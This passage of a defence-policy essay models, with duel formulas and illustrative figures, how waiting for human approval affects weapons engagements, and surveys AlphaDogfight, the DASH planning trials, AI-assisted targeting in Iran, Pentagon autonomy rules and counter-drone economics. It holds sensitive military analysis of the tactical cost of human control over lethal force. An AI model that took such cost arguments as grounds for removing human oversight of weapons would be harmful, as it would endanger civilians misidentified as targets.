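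His second example comes close to the limit. The early side fires every 12 seconds and kills with 20% of its shots. The late side kills with 80%, but it fires every 30 seconds and starts 30 seconds late. The late side wins 45.8% of the time. The early side fires three times before the first reply, and the chance that at least one of those shots kills is 48.8%, so even a perfect weapon could not raise the late side's chance of winning above 51.2%. If the delay lasted until the early side's fourth shot, at 36 seconds, that maximum would fall to 41%. The formula with a constant λ puts the limit against the same early side at about 42 seconds, so the two approaches roughly agree.

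*Truels, or the survival of the weakest*, a paper mainly about three-sided duels, gives the corresponding rule for two shooters who take turns. If the better shooter hits with probability a and the worse one with probability b, the worse shooter is more likely to win when it fires first and b is greater than a/(1 + a). Against an opponent who never misses, the first shooter only needs to hit more than half the time.

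### Seeing the enemy first

A delay only hurts if the enemy is shooting during it. Suppose that A detects B s seconds before B detects A, and the approval begins as soon as A has detected B. A then starts firing d − s seconds after B instead of d seconds after, so the formula becomes

P(A) = e^(−λB·(d − s)) × λA / (λA + λB), as long as s is no greater than d

In the faster duel with a ten-second approval, detecting B eight seconds earlier raises A's chance of winning from 18% to 41%, and detecting it ten seconds earlier restores the chance to 50%. If A detects B more than ten seconds earlier, it fires unopposed at first. With a 20-second lead, A spends ten seconds on approval, fires alone for another ten, and wins about 82% of the time. Good sensors can therefore make up for an approval that takes longer than the limit, which a better gun cannot do.

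Detection here means that A knows enough about the target for someone to begin deciding, because a commander can't approve an attack on a blip that might be an airliner. The s seconds start only at that point, and A loses the advantage if B sees A before then.

### How much faster the chain gets without the human

The time saved by removing the human, which advocates of removal often cite, has to be compared with the length of the whole kill chain. If a chain lasts 20 minutes and approval takes one of them, removing approval shortens the chain by 5%. If the chain lasts 40 seconds and approval takes 20 of them, removing it cuts the chain in half. These numbers are invented too, and real chains would have to be measured. But in this example the shorter approval takes up the larger share of its chain, so a state can't judge the burden of approval by timing its commanders alone.

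Automating the other steps also raises the share, even though the force then strikes sooner and the approval takes no longer than before. A large share doesn't necessarily mean a large loss in combat. Halving a 40-second chain gains nothing in the duel if the target can't shoot back and won't move, but saving only 5% of a 20-minute chain could be decisive if the enemy opens fire in the last minute and can expect a kill every ten seconds. A state can use the share to see how much faster it could be, but it needs a model like the duel to know what the extra speed is worth.

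### More targets than people can review

So far A has had one target to approve. Suppose instead that 40 drones arrive within a minute and each needs a separate decision before the minute is up. Suppose also that five people are on duty and each takes 20 seconds per decision (these numbers are again illustrative). Each person can make three decisions in the minute, so together they review 15 drones. If the defence may fire only at approved targets, it can't fire at the other 25.

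Extra staff can fix this shortage of throughput. With 14 people instead of five, all 40 drones would get a decision in time, unless too many arrived close together at the end. But in a duel with one enemy, extra staff wouldn't shorten A's wait for approval.

Faster decisions help with both problems, but perhaps less than hoped. If each decision took ten seconds, the five people would review 30 drones and leave ten unreviewed.

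### What the duel leaves out

The duel treats human approval only as lost time. It assumes that every kill is of the right target, so the formula counts the delay from A's deliberation but not the mistakes that deliberation prevents, and B loses nothing by firing at decoys or its own side. The model can therefore estimate how much a deliberation requirement disadvantages A, but not whether the benefits outweigh that disadvantage.

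The model also assumes that B knows where A is from the start. If A is well hidden, λB may be close to zero until A fires and reveals its position, in which case A can wait for approval at almost no risk. The basic duel also has no retreat and no ammunition limit, although Ancker describes extensions for limited ammunition, limited time and moving out of the way after a near miss. He considers only the fight itself, after the commanders have made their tactical and strategic choices. Washburn and Kress (2009) acknowledge in *Attrition Models*, a chapter of their combat modelling textbook, that models of this general kind also ignore morale and manoeuvre.

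Extending the model from one duel to a battle takes further assumptions. Brown (1963), in *Theory of Combat*, considers two forces that fight without replacements until one has nobody left. If the chance p that the next casualty falls on the enemy stays constant, the result follows Lanchester's linear law. Ancker likens this to two columns that meet head-on in a narrow pass, where only the leading pair can fight. For roughly even odds of winning, a large force then needs (1 − p)/p fighters for each enemy. That is about 4.4 to one with the 18% from the faster duel, and 103 to 100 with the 49% from the slower one.

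These ratios show how quickly a disadvantage in single engagements could add up, but they depend heavily on the model's assumptions. When many fighters on each side can shoot at one another at once, a different law applies and numbers count for more. Gafarian and Ancker's *The Two-on-One Stochastic Duel* shows that a duel with just one extra shooter can give different results from Lanchester's equations when the time between shots follows another pattern. Brown's forces also have no reserves to replace their losses. In the narrow pass, the slower side has to accept every duel, whereas a commander who knows that his launchers lose the ten-second duels can try to keep them out of range and fight the ten-minute ones.

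## The reply that speed decides only some kinds of engagement

Critics of the argument from speed grant that taking ten seconds to approve each shot can be fatal when an engagement lasts seconds, but they deny that most engagements are that short. A bridge, for example, can't move or shoot back. Most of the time needed to destroy it goes to finding out whether it matters, getting aircraft within range and supplying them with bombs. If that takes two days, the enemy gains little from the five minutes a commander spends considering the attack.

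Some advocates of autonomous weapons partly agree, including Hammes, who limits his proposal to engagements in which time is critical. They disagree with the critics about how many engagements are fast and how much the rest of a war depends on those.

### Sorting engagements by the time they allow

The time available runs from the moment a force knows enough about a target to decide whether to engage it until the target escapes, fires or hits something. The table compares this time with a one-minute approval. Most of the figures are rough orders of magnitude. The range for a watched person or vehicle is the one Hammes gives in The Cove for drone strikes, and the figure for close air combat comes from simulated dogfights in 2020.

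| Kind of engagement | Time available | Share taken by a one-minute approval | Usual target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Missile and drone interception | Seconds to a minute or so | All of it, or more | An incoming weapon |
| Close air combat | Under two minutes | More than half | An aircraft |
| Electronic and cyber exchanges | Milliseconds to days | From far too much to under 0.1% | A radio link, radar or network |
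| Brief exposure of a moving target | 2 to 20 minutes | 50% to 5% | A missile launcher or vehicle |
| Strike on a watched person or vehicle | Minutes to hours | 10% at ten minutes, under 1% at two hours | A suspected fighter |
| Planned strike on a fixed target | Days to years | Under 0.1% | A bunker, factory or headquarters |

Electronic and cyber exchanges are hard to classify. A radio that evades jamming may change frequency many times a second without an officer approving each change, while getting into an enemy's network unnoticed can take months. Jamming also kills nobody directly, so a requirement for human deliberation may not cover it.

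Moving targets are harder to hit than the percentages suggest, because the attacker can rarely use the whole time a target is exposed. Suppose a missile launcher leaves its tunnel for 20 minutes. The attacker's sensors spot it after five minutes, and the attacker's missile takes 12 minutes to arrive. That leaves three minutes for everything else, and a one-minute approval uses a third of that time.

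Interceptions, which allow little time for a decision, are usually aimed at missiles or drones, whereas planned strikes, which allow more time, usually hit buildings that may have bystanders inside. The delay for human approval therefore tends to matter least militarily where a mistake would kill the most bystanders. There are exceptions, such as when an air defence crew mistakes an airliner for an attacker.

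### What the dogfights tested

The best-known experiment is in close air combat. DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, sponsored the AlphaDogfight Trials to find out whether software could learn basic fighter manoeuvres, according to *AlphaDogfight Trials* (DeMay, White and colleagues, 2022). Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s against one another. On 20 August 2020 the winning program, from the company Heron Systems, fought a human F-16 pilot with the call sign "Banger", a graduate of the Air Force's weapons instructor course. The program won all five rounds in under two minutes, according to *An F-16 pilot took on A.I. in a dogfight. Here's who won* (Pressman, 2020). Banger did not get off a shot, according to *Machine beats man in air combat simulations* (Center for Public Integrity).

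The conditions favoured the software. C4ISRNET reported that the software had perfect information about the fight, which the event's expert commentators said never happens in the air. A real pilot has to find his enemy by eye or with sensors, and can lose him. Banger sat in a virtual-reality headset with a joystick, without the physical cues of a cockpit. The program took shots that pilots' training rules forbid, and nobody had yet trained it to follow safety rules, according to Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024). It also repeatedly made the mistake of turning away from its opponent towards his predicted position, but its aim was good enough to make up for this.

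The trials set a human pilot against a software pilot, so they did not test the comparison that matters for a deliberation requirement, which is between software that waits for approval and software that doesn't. Flying and aiming take hundreds of small corrections, but choosing to attack a particular aircraft is one decision. A person could make it before the two jets close and leave the rest to the software. That would meet the requirement as long as the software stuck to that aircraft. In a crowded fight it might have to switch to another one, and the lack of time for a person to deliberate about the new target would then be a disadvantage.

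Taking the pilot out of the cockpit could also let a jet perform manoeuvres that a human body couldn't withstand. The Lowy Institute's *Speed over judgement is winning the AI arms race* recounts Scharre's description of software flying simulated F-16s in this way. A state that wanted this advantage would have to send its approval to the jet by radio, so it would have to worry more about jamming than about reaction times.

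DARPA then moved the software into a real aircraft, the X-62A, an F-16 modified so that a computer can fly it. The early flights used simulated opponents and weapons, and their results differed somewhat from those in simulation (DARPA, 2023). Another program flew the same jet in one-on-one fights beyond visual range, also against a simulated adversary, according to the Air Force Research Laboratory. Flights against a crewed F-16 followed in 2023. DARPA's *ACE Program Achieves World First for AI in Aerospace* (2024) describes them as the first of their kind. The US Air Force counted 21 test flights and more than 100,000 changed lines of flight-critical software. Safety pilots sat in the X-62A throughout, according to The Aviationist's *AI Flew X-62 VISTA During Simulated Dogfight Against Manned F-16* (2024).

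These flights showed that software can dogfight outside a simulator, but they are weaker evidence of how it would perform in combat. It remains unclear whether the software found the other jet with the X-62A's own sensors or received its position from outside. If it received the position, it again had more information than a pilot would have in war. The testers were also mainly interested in trust. Colonel James Valpiani, who commanded the Air Force's test pilot school, told Defense News that dogfighting was a good test of trust because it is so dangerous.

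### Planning in seconds

The best measurements for slower engagements come from DASH (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming), three two-week experiments that the US Air Force ran in Las Vegas in 2025. Programmers watched military crews at work, wrote software to help them, and compared the results with those of unaided crews.

In DASH 2, held in the summer, the task was to match an aircraft and a weapon to a target. Major General Robert Claude, who represented the Space Force on the team in charge, said the software produced ten options in about eight seconds, while the human crews produced three in about 16 minutes. But not all of the software's options were workable, he told The War Zone in *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*. For example, it might choose a weapon with an infrared seeker for a target under cloud. The Pentagon said the software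 was about as accurate as the humans, and that changing one algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to more than 90%.

DASH 3, in September, covered whole courses of action, such as how a bomber should approach a target and which tankers, jammers and other aircraft should support it. Henley (2026) reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that the software took less than a minute and the humans about 19 minutes. Judges found 97% of the best program's plans viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the humans' plans.

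These figures come from the organisers, and the last comparison is between the best of several programs and typical human performance. The simulation also could not fully include weather, which matters because Claude had cited cloud when he explained the bad options in DASH 2. Staff introduced weather by hand, for instance by announcing that an airfield had closed. One participant, an air battle manager, described some of the plans as "80% solutions" that gave her a good starting point. Even allowing generously for these limitations, the saving in time is very large.

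A state that keeps human approval can still get nearly all of that saving. Suppose a commander takes two minutes to approve a plan. With the DASH 2 times, planning and approval together take 18 minutes if the planning is done by hand and 2 minutes and 8 seconds if it is done with software. Dropping approval would cut the second figure to 8 seconds. The state with software and a human approver is still nearly 14 minutes ahead of an enemy who plans by hand and skips approval, but it is two minutes behind an enemy who has the same software and no approver. Those two minutes could let a moving launcher escape but would hardly matter if the target were a factory.

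The approver also has to check the software's options. In DASH 2, two companies' programs each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, about 300 per problem. No commander could read them all, so the software has to choose which few he sees. Claude expected to need a human in the loop "for the foreseeable future" to make sure an option would work at all. A side that skipped this check would save two minutes, but it would sometimes send the wrong weapon.

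### Two thousand targets in 96 hours

The most quoted figure for AI in war comes from Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, who swore in a court declaration that AI helped American forces "deploy over 2,000 munitions to 2,000 distinct targets within 96 hours" in Iran. Task & Purpose's *AI is meant to speed up ‘kill chain,’ not control it* confirmed that the declaration was authentic. It was made in a lawsuit brought by the NAACP, an American civil rights organisation, over gas turbines that power the data centres behind Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. Bloomberg Government's *Trump DOJ Says xAI Gas Turbines Needed for National Security* (2026) reported that the Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the case in June 2026, arguing that the suit threatened the power supply for AI that supports military operations.

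The count is believable. Bloomberg Government's *US Military Relying on AI as Tool to Speed Iran Operations* (2026) had already reported more than 2,000 targets in the first days of the campaign, 1,000 of them in the first 24 hours. It is less certain how much of this AI made possible, and which AI. In its filing, the government credited a military version of Grok, according to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *USA Justice Department seeks dismissal of Clean Air Act suit against xAI*. A month earlier, Stanley (2026) had told Congress in *Written Statement for the Record* that two other systems, the Maven Smart System and the War Data Platform, enabled American forces to strike more than 13,000 targets. The government's lawyers needed Grok to be important, so their account of what it did deserves some suspicion.

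Maven combines radar signals, drone and satellite images and intercepted communications into one picture. Klare (2026) explains in *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* that it can then suggest which unit should attack a target, with which weapon and from which direction. This work used to depend on analysts being available. Joseph Votel, who led US Central Command from 2016 to 2019, told Task & Purpose that his command often left information unused because it had too few analysts.

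Stanley told Congress that the systems had cut targeting timelines "from days into seconds". He can't have meant the whole kill chain, since aircraft still had to fly to Iran, and in the same statement he said that synchronising targeting across the region had gone from weeks to hours. DefenseScoop reported that Admiral Brad Cooper, who commanded the campaign, said in March that AI tools had cut processes from hours or days to seconds, but that humans would "always make final decisions on what to shoot". The figure of 2,000 targets is therefore evidence of very fast preparation with humans still approving the strikes, not of machines attacking on their own.

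Critics have asked how much real review was possible at that pace. The Cove's *90 Second War* calculates that, with about 900 strikes in the first 12 hours, each target could have had at most 48 seconds of human review. That is right if one person reviewed every target in turn. Twenty people working in parallel would have had 16 minutes for each, and officers can approve a fixed target before the first aircraft takes off. Neither the calculation nor the official statements therefore establish whether the review was hasty or careful. In *Defence AI Beyond the Headlines*, from the London defence institute RUSI, Hüsch, Joshi and Sylvia conclude that the degree of human oversight in Iran remains unclear. If officers approved in name only, the campaign is weak evidence of what a military loses by really deliberating.

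People can also deliberate about a planned strike long before they are under time pressure. Burak Oktenli uses Operation Midnight Hammer as his model in RUSI's *The Hour That Worked*. In June 2025, seven American B-2 bombers dropped 14 very large bombs on two Iranian nuclear sites over roughly 25 minutes. Engineers had spent years testing the bomb, and planners had chosen the targets, the weapon and the number of bombs beforehand, which left the crews almost nothing to decide.

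He contrasts this with the first day of the 2026 campaign, when an American cruise missile hit a school in the Iranian town of Minab and killed at least 156 people, most of them children. The building had once been part of a military compound, and preliminary findings suggest that the targeting data were about nine years old. Oktenli thinks the rush removed the step at which someone would have checked. Hüsch, Joshi and Sylvia blame human carelessness with intelligence, probably made worse by cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm. On either account, the school had been there for years, so the attackers would have lost practically nothing by checking for another ten minutes.

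Oktenli concedes that no army can script most of its operations this way. He asks only that at some identifiable point, whatever the pace, a person exercise authority and check that the data are current.

### What a faster loop cannot supply

James Johnson, a political scientist at the University of Aberdeen, argues, more fundamentally, that people who want to speed up Boyd's OODA loop (observe, orient, decide, act) have misunderstood it. In *Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines*, Johnson (2022) goes back to the version Boyd drew late in his life. In that version, orientation also shapes what a commander looks for, which choices occur to him and how he carries them out, and he revises his orientation as he goes along.

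Johnson gives several reasons why software can't take this over. Machine learning finds patterns in past data, and wars seldom repeat themselves. There are hardly any data on nuclear war, so programmers would have to make them up in simulations. An enemy will also look for actions missing from the training data and use them. Unlike software, people faced with something new can guess at the best explanation and change their approach, though they often get it wrong. Johnson also argues that some decisions aren't predictions, such as which interests are worth soldiers' lives and when a state should stop escalating and seek peace. He counts AlphaDogfight among the narrow tasks with fixed rules that AI does well.

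He also quotes Boyd's point that small units move faster than headquarters and have to fit into the slower rhythm of the levels above them, or the force stops working as a whole. A battery that destroys 50 targets by noon has gained little time for its army if the brigade that should advance through the gap can't move until the next morning.

The DASH 3 results count against Johnson's doubt in 2022 that AI could reliably help with planning in complex combat, though only in a simulated scenario that people had set up in advance. His argument also falls short of justifying a deliberation requirement. If it is right, people should decide what a war is for and how to fight it, but a general could do both and still let missiles pick their own targets.

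Johnson partly supports the critics, but he also disagrees with their proposal to separate the few fast engagements from the many slow ones and automate only the fast ones, if any. He thinks such boundaries won't hold, because a small tactical decision can have strategic effects and because people under time pressure rely on machines more than they intend to. In his view, automating at the tactical level makes human involvement more important at every level.

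Supply and numbers matter whatever the commander's state of mind. Striking 2,000 targets took more than 2,000 munitions, and a force with only 500 could not have done it however fast it made decisions. Stanley, who has good reason to praise fast software, told Congress that firing a multi-million-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone was "a losing equation". He pointed to Ukraine, where factories make millions of drones a year, many for less than $1,000 each. He thinks large numbers of cheap weapons, together with rapid iteration, are coming to define modern conflict. Rapid iteration depends on how fast engineers can change a design, and requiring a human to approve each strike doesn't slow them down.

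### When the fast engagements decide the slow ones

Counting the engagements that speed decides can understate its importance, because a few engagements may determine the outcome of the others and of the war. If an aircraft carrier sinks while its crew waits for permission to fire at an incoming missile, its aircraft won't fly any of the strikes planned for the next month, however long the planners had to deliberate over them. An army that has lost control of the air may be unable to move supplies by day.

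The argument from speed is correct for ships, and critics who accept it generally want interception automated and human approval kept for everything else. Control of the air depends less on speed, because a state can win much of it without dogfights. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that Iran's fighters did not fly during Operation Midnight Hammer and that its missile batteries apparently never detected the bombers. According to the White House, American forces hit 1,500 air defence targets in 38 days during the 2026 campaign. When planners know a radar's position, or a fighter is parked in a shelter, a human has time to approve the attack.

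But Iran was a much weaker opponent. A stronger one would have more fighters in the air, and would switch its radars on briefly, then move them, which would turn a slow engagement into a fast one. The Iranian campaigns show that control of the air need not depend on split-second decisions, but it still might in a war between equals.

More engagements may also come to depend on speed. Hammes expects engagement times to keep falling as weapons improve, and better planning software has a similar effect. When planning took 16 minutes, a state could not hit a launcher that was exposed for ten, with or without an approver. Once planning takes eight seconds, the state can hit it, and a two-minute approval that used to make no difference can now cause a miss. The state is still better off than before, since it can hit some launchers that it used to miss. It is worse off only in comparison with an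 enemy who has the same software and doesn't wait for approval.

Faster weapons don't always make approval harder, however. A faster missile leaves the defender less time to decide but gives the attacker more. If the missile in the launcher example needed five minutes instead of 12, the attacker would have ten minutes to decide instead of three. The attacker could also send a drone to circle nearby and, if the radio link holds, approve the strike when only a short flight remains. The enemy would respond by keeping the launchers in the open for less time. The list of engagements that speed decides will therefore probably grow to include more interceptions and more strikes on moving targets. It won't include strikes on bridges and factories, because they don't move.

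Small delays may also add up. Virginia Watson, who writes for a Pentagon-funded research centre in Hawaii, makes the best case for this worry in *Algorithmic Speed and The Future of Lethality*. She argues that advantage is shifting from weapons to the speed at which a whole force senses, decides and coordinates. As targeting shrinks from hours to minutes and then to seconds, she says, an enemy has less chance to adapt, so gains that look trivial in one strike change the whole contest. She offers no measurements. She also doesn't recommend removing people from decisions, and says the winner is the side that can decide faster "without losing control".

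For planned strikes, approval delays mostly don't accumulate, because people can approve different targets at the same time. Approving 13,000 targets at one minute each takes about 217 hours of work, or about 11 hours for each of 20 officers over 38 days. Delays do accumulate when each strike depends on the result of the one before, as when planners wait to see whether a radar is out of action before sending bombers past it. If the force had ten such steps a day, each with two minutes of approval, it would lose 20 minutes a day.

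Watson's argument is strongest for moving targets, because a launcher that gets away can fire again. Suppose an enemy has 100 launchers, each of which fires one missile every time it comes out, and that waiting for approval lowers a state's chance of destroying a launcher on any one outing from 30% to 25%. The average launcher then fires four missiles before it is destroyed instead of about 3.3, so the enemy fires 400 missiles instead of 333. The harm from the extra 67 missiles depends largely on how many the state's defences can stop.

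## The reply that defence can be automated while attack waits for a human

Some people favour a compromise in which supervised machines shoot down incoming weapons and a person still approves every attack. They accept that a human is too slow to stop a salvo of missiles, but deny that a human is too slow to approve the state's own strikes. A state that intercepts well can tolerate some delay in attacking. If waiting for approval lets an enemy fire 67 extra missiles, a defence that stops nine in ten lets about seven of them through, while one that stops half lets through more than 30.

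### Why the attacker can wait

An attacker chooses when to begin, so staff can pick the target days ahead and the commander can have it checked again before approving the strike. In June 2025, Ukraine attacked airfields deep inside Russia with small quadcopter drones in Operation Spiderweb. Each drone could adjust its flight after losing its radio signal and pick out targets with its own camera software, but Just Security reports that operators still selected the final target groups by hand. Airfields don't move and the Ukrainians had chosen the day, so the time operators took probably did little to weaken the attack.

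A defender has only the time between detecting an incoming weapon and being hit by it, and the enemy largely controls when both happen. The enemy can also launch a saturation attack, with too many missiles or drones for the defenders to decide on each one. The defenders can still deliberate, but they must do so beforehand, when they decide where their own weapons may fire and at what kinds of object.

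Mistaken interceptions are also less likely to kill civilians than mistaken attacks, because hardly any civilian craft move like a missile closing on a ship. Interceptions can still kill the wrong people. In 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down a British and an American jet over Iraq, killing their crews, and wreckage from anything shot down over a city falls where people live.

Jamming is also less of a problem for the defender. The sailors who supervise a ship's gun are on board and connected to the gun by cable, while an attacking drone may be hundreds of kilometres from the person who has to approve its target. The compromise therefore answers the arguments from speed and saturation but mostly does not answer the argument from lost links.

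The duel model gives an idea of what the compromise could be worth. When two equal sides each expect a kill every ten seconds, and A spends ten seconds on approval, A wins 18% of the time. Suppose A gets an automatic defence that stops four in five of B's shots. B's λ falls from 0.1 to 0.02, and A's chance becomes

P(A) = e^(−0.02 × 10) × 0.1 / (0.1 + 0.02)

or about 68%. If B has an equally good defence, A wins about 41% of the time, compared with 50% if it didn't have to wait. Ten seconds of deliberation thus cost A 32 percentage points when neither side had a shield and nine when both did. The figure of four in five is invented, and the calculation assumes that the defence never runs out of ammunition. But it shows that automating the defence can make human approval of attacks much cheaper, even against an enemy who has automated both.

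### Weapons that already work this way

Navies have divided defence from attack in roughly this way for decades. The Phalanx is a large rapid-fire gun that protects ships at close range. If more missiles come in than the crew can handle, an operator can switch on an algorithm that picks and hits them automatically, as Horowitz explained to Schneider. A person still decides whether the ship is under attack. Aegis in its autonomous mode and Patriot batteries on land can also fire automatically while a crew watches.

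The US Department of Defense's *DoD Directive 3000.09, Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023) requires a senior review for autonomous weapons but exempts operator-supervised ones that select and attack "materiel targets" as part of "local defense to intercept attempted time-critical or saturation attacks". Materiel means equipment, so a weapon that selects people as targets still needs the review. To be exempt, the weapon must protect either an installation with personnel or a vehicle, ship or aircraft with people on board. The defense still counts as "local" if the weapon is elsewhere and protects the installation over a network.

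A separate exemption covers supervised weapons that defend drones and uncrewed vessels on operations. These weapons too may engage only materiel targets, but this exemption omits the words "local", "time-critical" and "saturation". On a plain reading, an automatic gun that no senior official had reviewed could protect an uncrewed boat on its way to attack a harbour. The remaining exemptions cover semi-autonomous weapons and autonomous ones that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force against equipment, for instance to disable an engine.

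These exemptions remove only the senior review. Testing, legal review and the duty to allow "appropriate levels of human judgment" remain. Officials must record why a weapon qualifies, before formal development and again before fielding. Commanders need senior approval to use or modify it for any purpose outside the exemptions.

The directive does not apply to "autonomous or semi-autonomous cyberspace capabilities", whether they protect a network or break into one. It doesn't cover mines either, although no human chooses a mine's victim. A state that wanted to require human deliberation for every attack would need other rules for both.

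Some weapons can already attack without waiting for a human. Since the early 1990s, the Israeli Harpy drone has been able to find, attack and destroy radars by itself, which arguably makes it an autonomous weapon by the Pentagon's definition, Just Security notes. The same article found no reports that the United States has deployed offensive fully autonomous weapons, but also no official statement that it hasn't. American doctrine may be moving away from reserving attack decisions for humans. The targeting manual approved in April 2026, which governs how American forces choose what to fire at, foresees "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring", according to the Bloomberg report on NDTV. This would put a human on the loop for attack as well as defence. The report says the manual also warns that the speed of future warfare may require completely autonomous systems.

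### What counter-drone defence shows

Cheap drones have made interception depend on money as much as reaction time. Firing a multi-million-dollar missile at a $20,000 drone is Stanley's "losing equation", which an attacker can exploit by sending more drones. By 2025, Ukraine was using interceptor drones that cost a few thousand dollars each. These small, fast aircraft ram an incoming drone or explode beside it.

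The cost of stopping a drone depends on how often interceptors succeed as well as on the price of each one. If an interceptor costs $3,000 and succeeds half the time, each drone it stops costs the defender $6,000, well below the price of a $20,000 drone. If it succeeds one time in ten, each drone stopped costs $30,000 and the attacker has the cost advantage again (though the defender also saves whatever the drone would have hit). A high overall interception rate doesn't show that the defender is spending less than the attacker, since a defender can reach it by firing a great many interceptors.

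Pilots on the ground have flown most of these interceptors, though in some models software takes over near the end of the flight. So the Ukrainian experience is evidence that interception can be cheap, but not yet that it can work without people. A slow drone also leaves time for a person to decide. If a crew detects a drone 60 kilometres away, flying at 180 kilometres an hour, they have 20 minutes. The pressure to automate arises because an attack by several hundred drones in one night can need more pilots than a country has. Software that flies the interceptors would relieve most of that pressure, and one officer could still approve the targets, singly or in groups. Ballistic and sea-skimming missiles leave too little time for such approval.

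On 28 September 2026, US Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memorandum to get counter-drone weapons to troops faster by reducing paperwork delays. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* reports that lawyers should finish reviewing such a weapon within ten days of receiving the information they need, and that an official who rejects a request must sign an explanation. If an approving official hasn't acted after 30 days, the person who made the request must notify Hegseth's office. The Pentagon aims to cut the time needed for one kind of approval, the authority to operate a tested system, from months to days or weeks, according to its announcement, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*.

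*Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) quotes Hegseth's promise that protection against drones "will not be delayed by self-imposed restrictions". Under the corrected version, dated 5 November, officials must log any delay or refusal as a "risk of inaction". According to the announcement, the memorandum leaves the existing rules on operational use unchanged. It cuts the months a unit waits to receive a weapon and does not shorten the time for human approval before the weapon fires, although "self-imposed restrictions" could be read to include a requirement for human deliberation.

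The memorandum also covers a setting where the usual case for automatic defence is weaker. Unauthorised drones have been flying over American bases in peacetime, with civil aircraft overhead and houses near the fence. Such a drone may belong to a hobbyist, and a mistaken shot there is more likely to hurt a bystander than one fired from a warship at sea.

### Whether automation favours the defender

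The compromise works best if defence is cheaper than attack. Jervis (1978) argued in *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* that how far states threaten each other by protecting themselves depends on this cost difference and on whether they can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones.

Jervis breaks the balance between offence and defence into two questions. The first is whether a state has to spend more or less than a dollar to offset each dollar its rival spends on forces for attack. The second is whether, with the forces both sides already have, it is better to attack first or wait to be attacked. If defence is cheaper, a state can answer a rival's build-up with a smaller one, the rival's next step can be smaller still, and the race slows. If attacking first gives an advantage, even a peaceful government has reason to do so in a crisis before the other side does. Automatic interceptors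 that reliably beat attacks would therefore ease the race in speed that Scharre fears. If they could also be told apart from attack weapons, peaceful states could recognise one another by what they bought, and would get some warning when a neighbour began to buy attack weapons.

Jervis was wary of concluding that a cheap new weapon had given defence the advantage. After the Arab-Israeli war of 1973, early analyses held that defence was dominant again because missiles costing $20,000 could destroy tanks costing $500,000 and far more expensive aircraft. Further study cast doubt on this, and Jervis declined to judge. People who now draw large conclusions about whether cheap drones favour attack or defence could make the same mistake.

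The balance between attack and defence can also change simply because both sides buy more of the weapons they already have. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, show this first with a ground invasion. An attacker can strike at any of ten points along a front and needs twice the defender's strength at a point to break through. One unit is the largest number of troops that can usefully fight at one point. The defender doesn't know where the attack will come, so he spreads his force evenly, while the attacker concentrates his.

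If each side has one unit, the attacker sends its whole unit to one point, where it meets a tenth of a unit of defence. The attacker loses twice that amount, so 0.8 units get through. Applying their formula to larger forces gives the following results.

| Size of each side's force, in units | Attacking force that breaks through |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.8 |
| 2 | 1.2 |
| 3 | 1.2 |
| 4 | 0.8 |
| 5 | 0 |

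When both sides' forces grow, the attacker benefits at first because he can exploit more gaps, but eventually the defender has enough troops to hold every point. Garfinkel and Dafoe call this offensive-then-defensive scaling, and they find the same pattern in the search for unknown software flaws. If a system has ten flaws and each side finds five at random, the attacker finds an average of 2.5 that the defender has missed. If each side finds nine, that average falls to 0.9. Automated search tools may help the defender reach the later stage sooner, particularly if both sides' tools tend to find the same flaws.

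Missile defence probably doesn't follow the pattern. For a ship under attack, they adapt a formula from Washburn and Kress:

expected hits = Q × A × (1 − P)^(D/A)

If an interceptor has a 0.7 chance of destroying its missile, and a missile that gets through has a 0.5 chance of hitting the ship, then ten missiles against 20 interceptors, with two assigned to each missile, produce 0.45 hits on average. Twenty missiles against 40 interceptors produce 0.9 hits, and 100 against 200 produce 4.5, which few ships would survive. The defender can't close every gap by adding interceptors, because too many would get in one another's way.

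Human approval affects D in this formula. If the ship's crew has to approve each shot and so has time for only one interceptor per missile, D falls from 20 to 10 and the expected hits rise from 0.45 to 1.5. Automating the defence is clearly worth it against an attack of any given size, but it doesn't stop an enemy from sending a larger one, which the enemy may be able to afford if its factories are automated too.

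Drone swarms might be better for the defender. Defending drones can hover around a target, coordinate closely and take on several attackers in turn, so enough of them might close off the airspace around it. Garfinkel and Dafoe consider this "plausible but far from certain", and expect the early growth of swarms to help attackers either way. Their analysis also assumes that other drones are the main defence, so guns or microwave weapons could change its conclusions.

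Partly effective automatic defences could even leave states worse off. Bressler, Trager and Dafoe (2024), in *The Offense Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy*, model two states that choose how much to arm and whether to attack. The states do best when defence has a large advantage, because a few weapons are enough to deter. They do worse when offence has a large advantage, because war is likely, though it tends to be short and relatively cheap. They do worst in between, where deterring an attack takes many weapons. If automatic interceptors moved the balance from a large offensive advantage to this middle range, states might pay more for security than before. This result comes from a model and concerns the welfare of both states, not whether one of them would lose by keeping human approval.

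The literature on drones doesn't support a confident answer on whether they favour attack or defence. *Why Drones Have Not Revolutionized War*, an article in *International Security*, disputes the common view that drones have tipped the balance towards attack. It argues that drones are vulnerable to attack from the air and the ground and need costly equipment and trained operators. Cogan and Panda, in *Revisiting the offense-defense balance*, think drones can help Taiwan defend itself against China by wearing down an invading force and disrupting its supplies, if Taiwan can buy them cheaply, keep producing them and cope with Chinese countermeasures.

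### Where attack and defence run together

Taiwan's case shows that "defence" is ambiguous in this compromise. Taiwan would be defending itself if it resisted an invasion, but a drone that sank a landing ship would still be attacking, so somebody would have to approve the ship as a target. This may be bearable, since a landing ship takes hours to cross the strait. But the rule has to depend on what the weapon is shooting at rather than who started the war, so a state can't automate everything it does in self-defence and still claim to have kept the rule.

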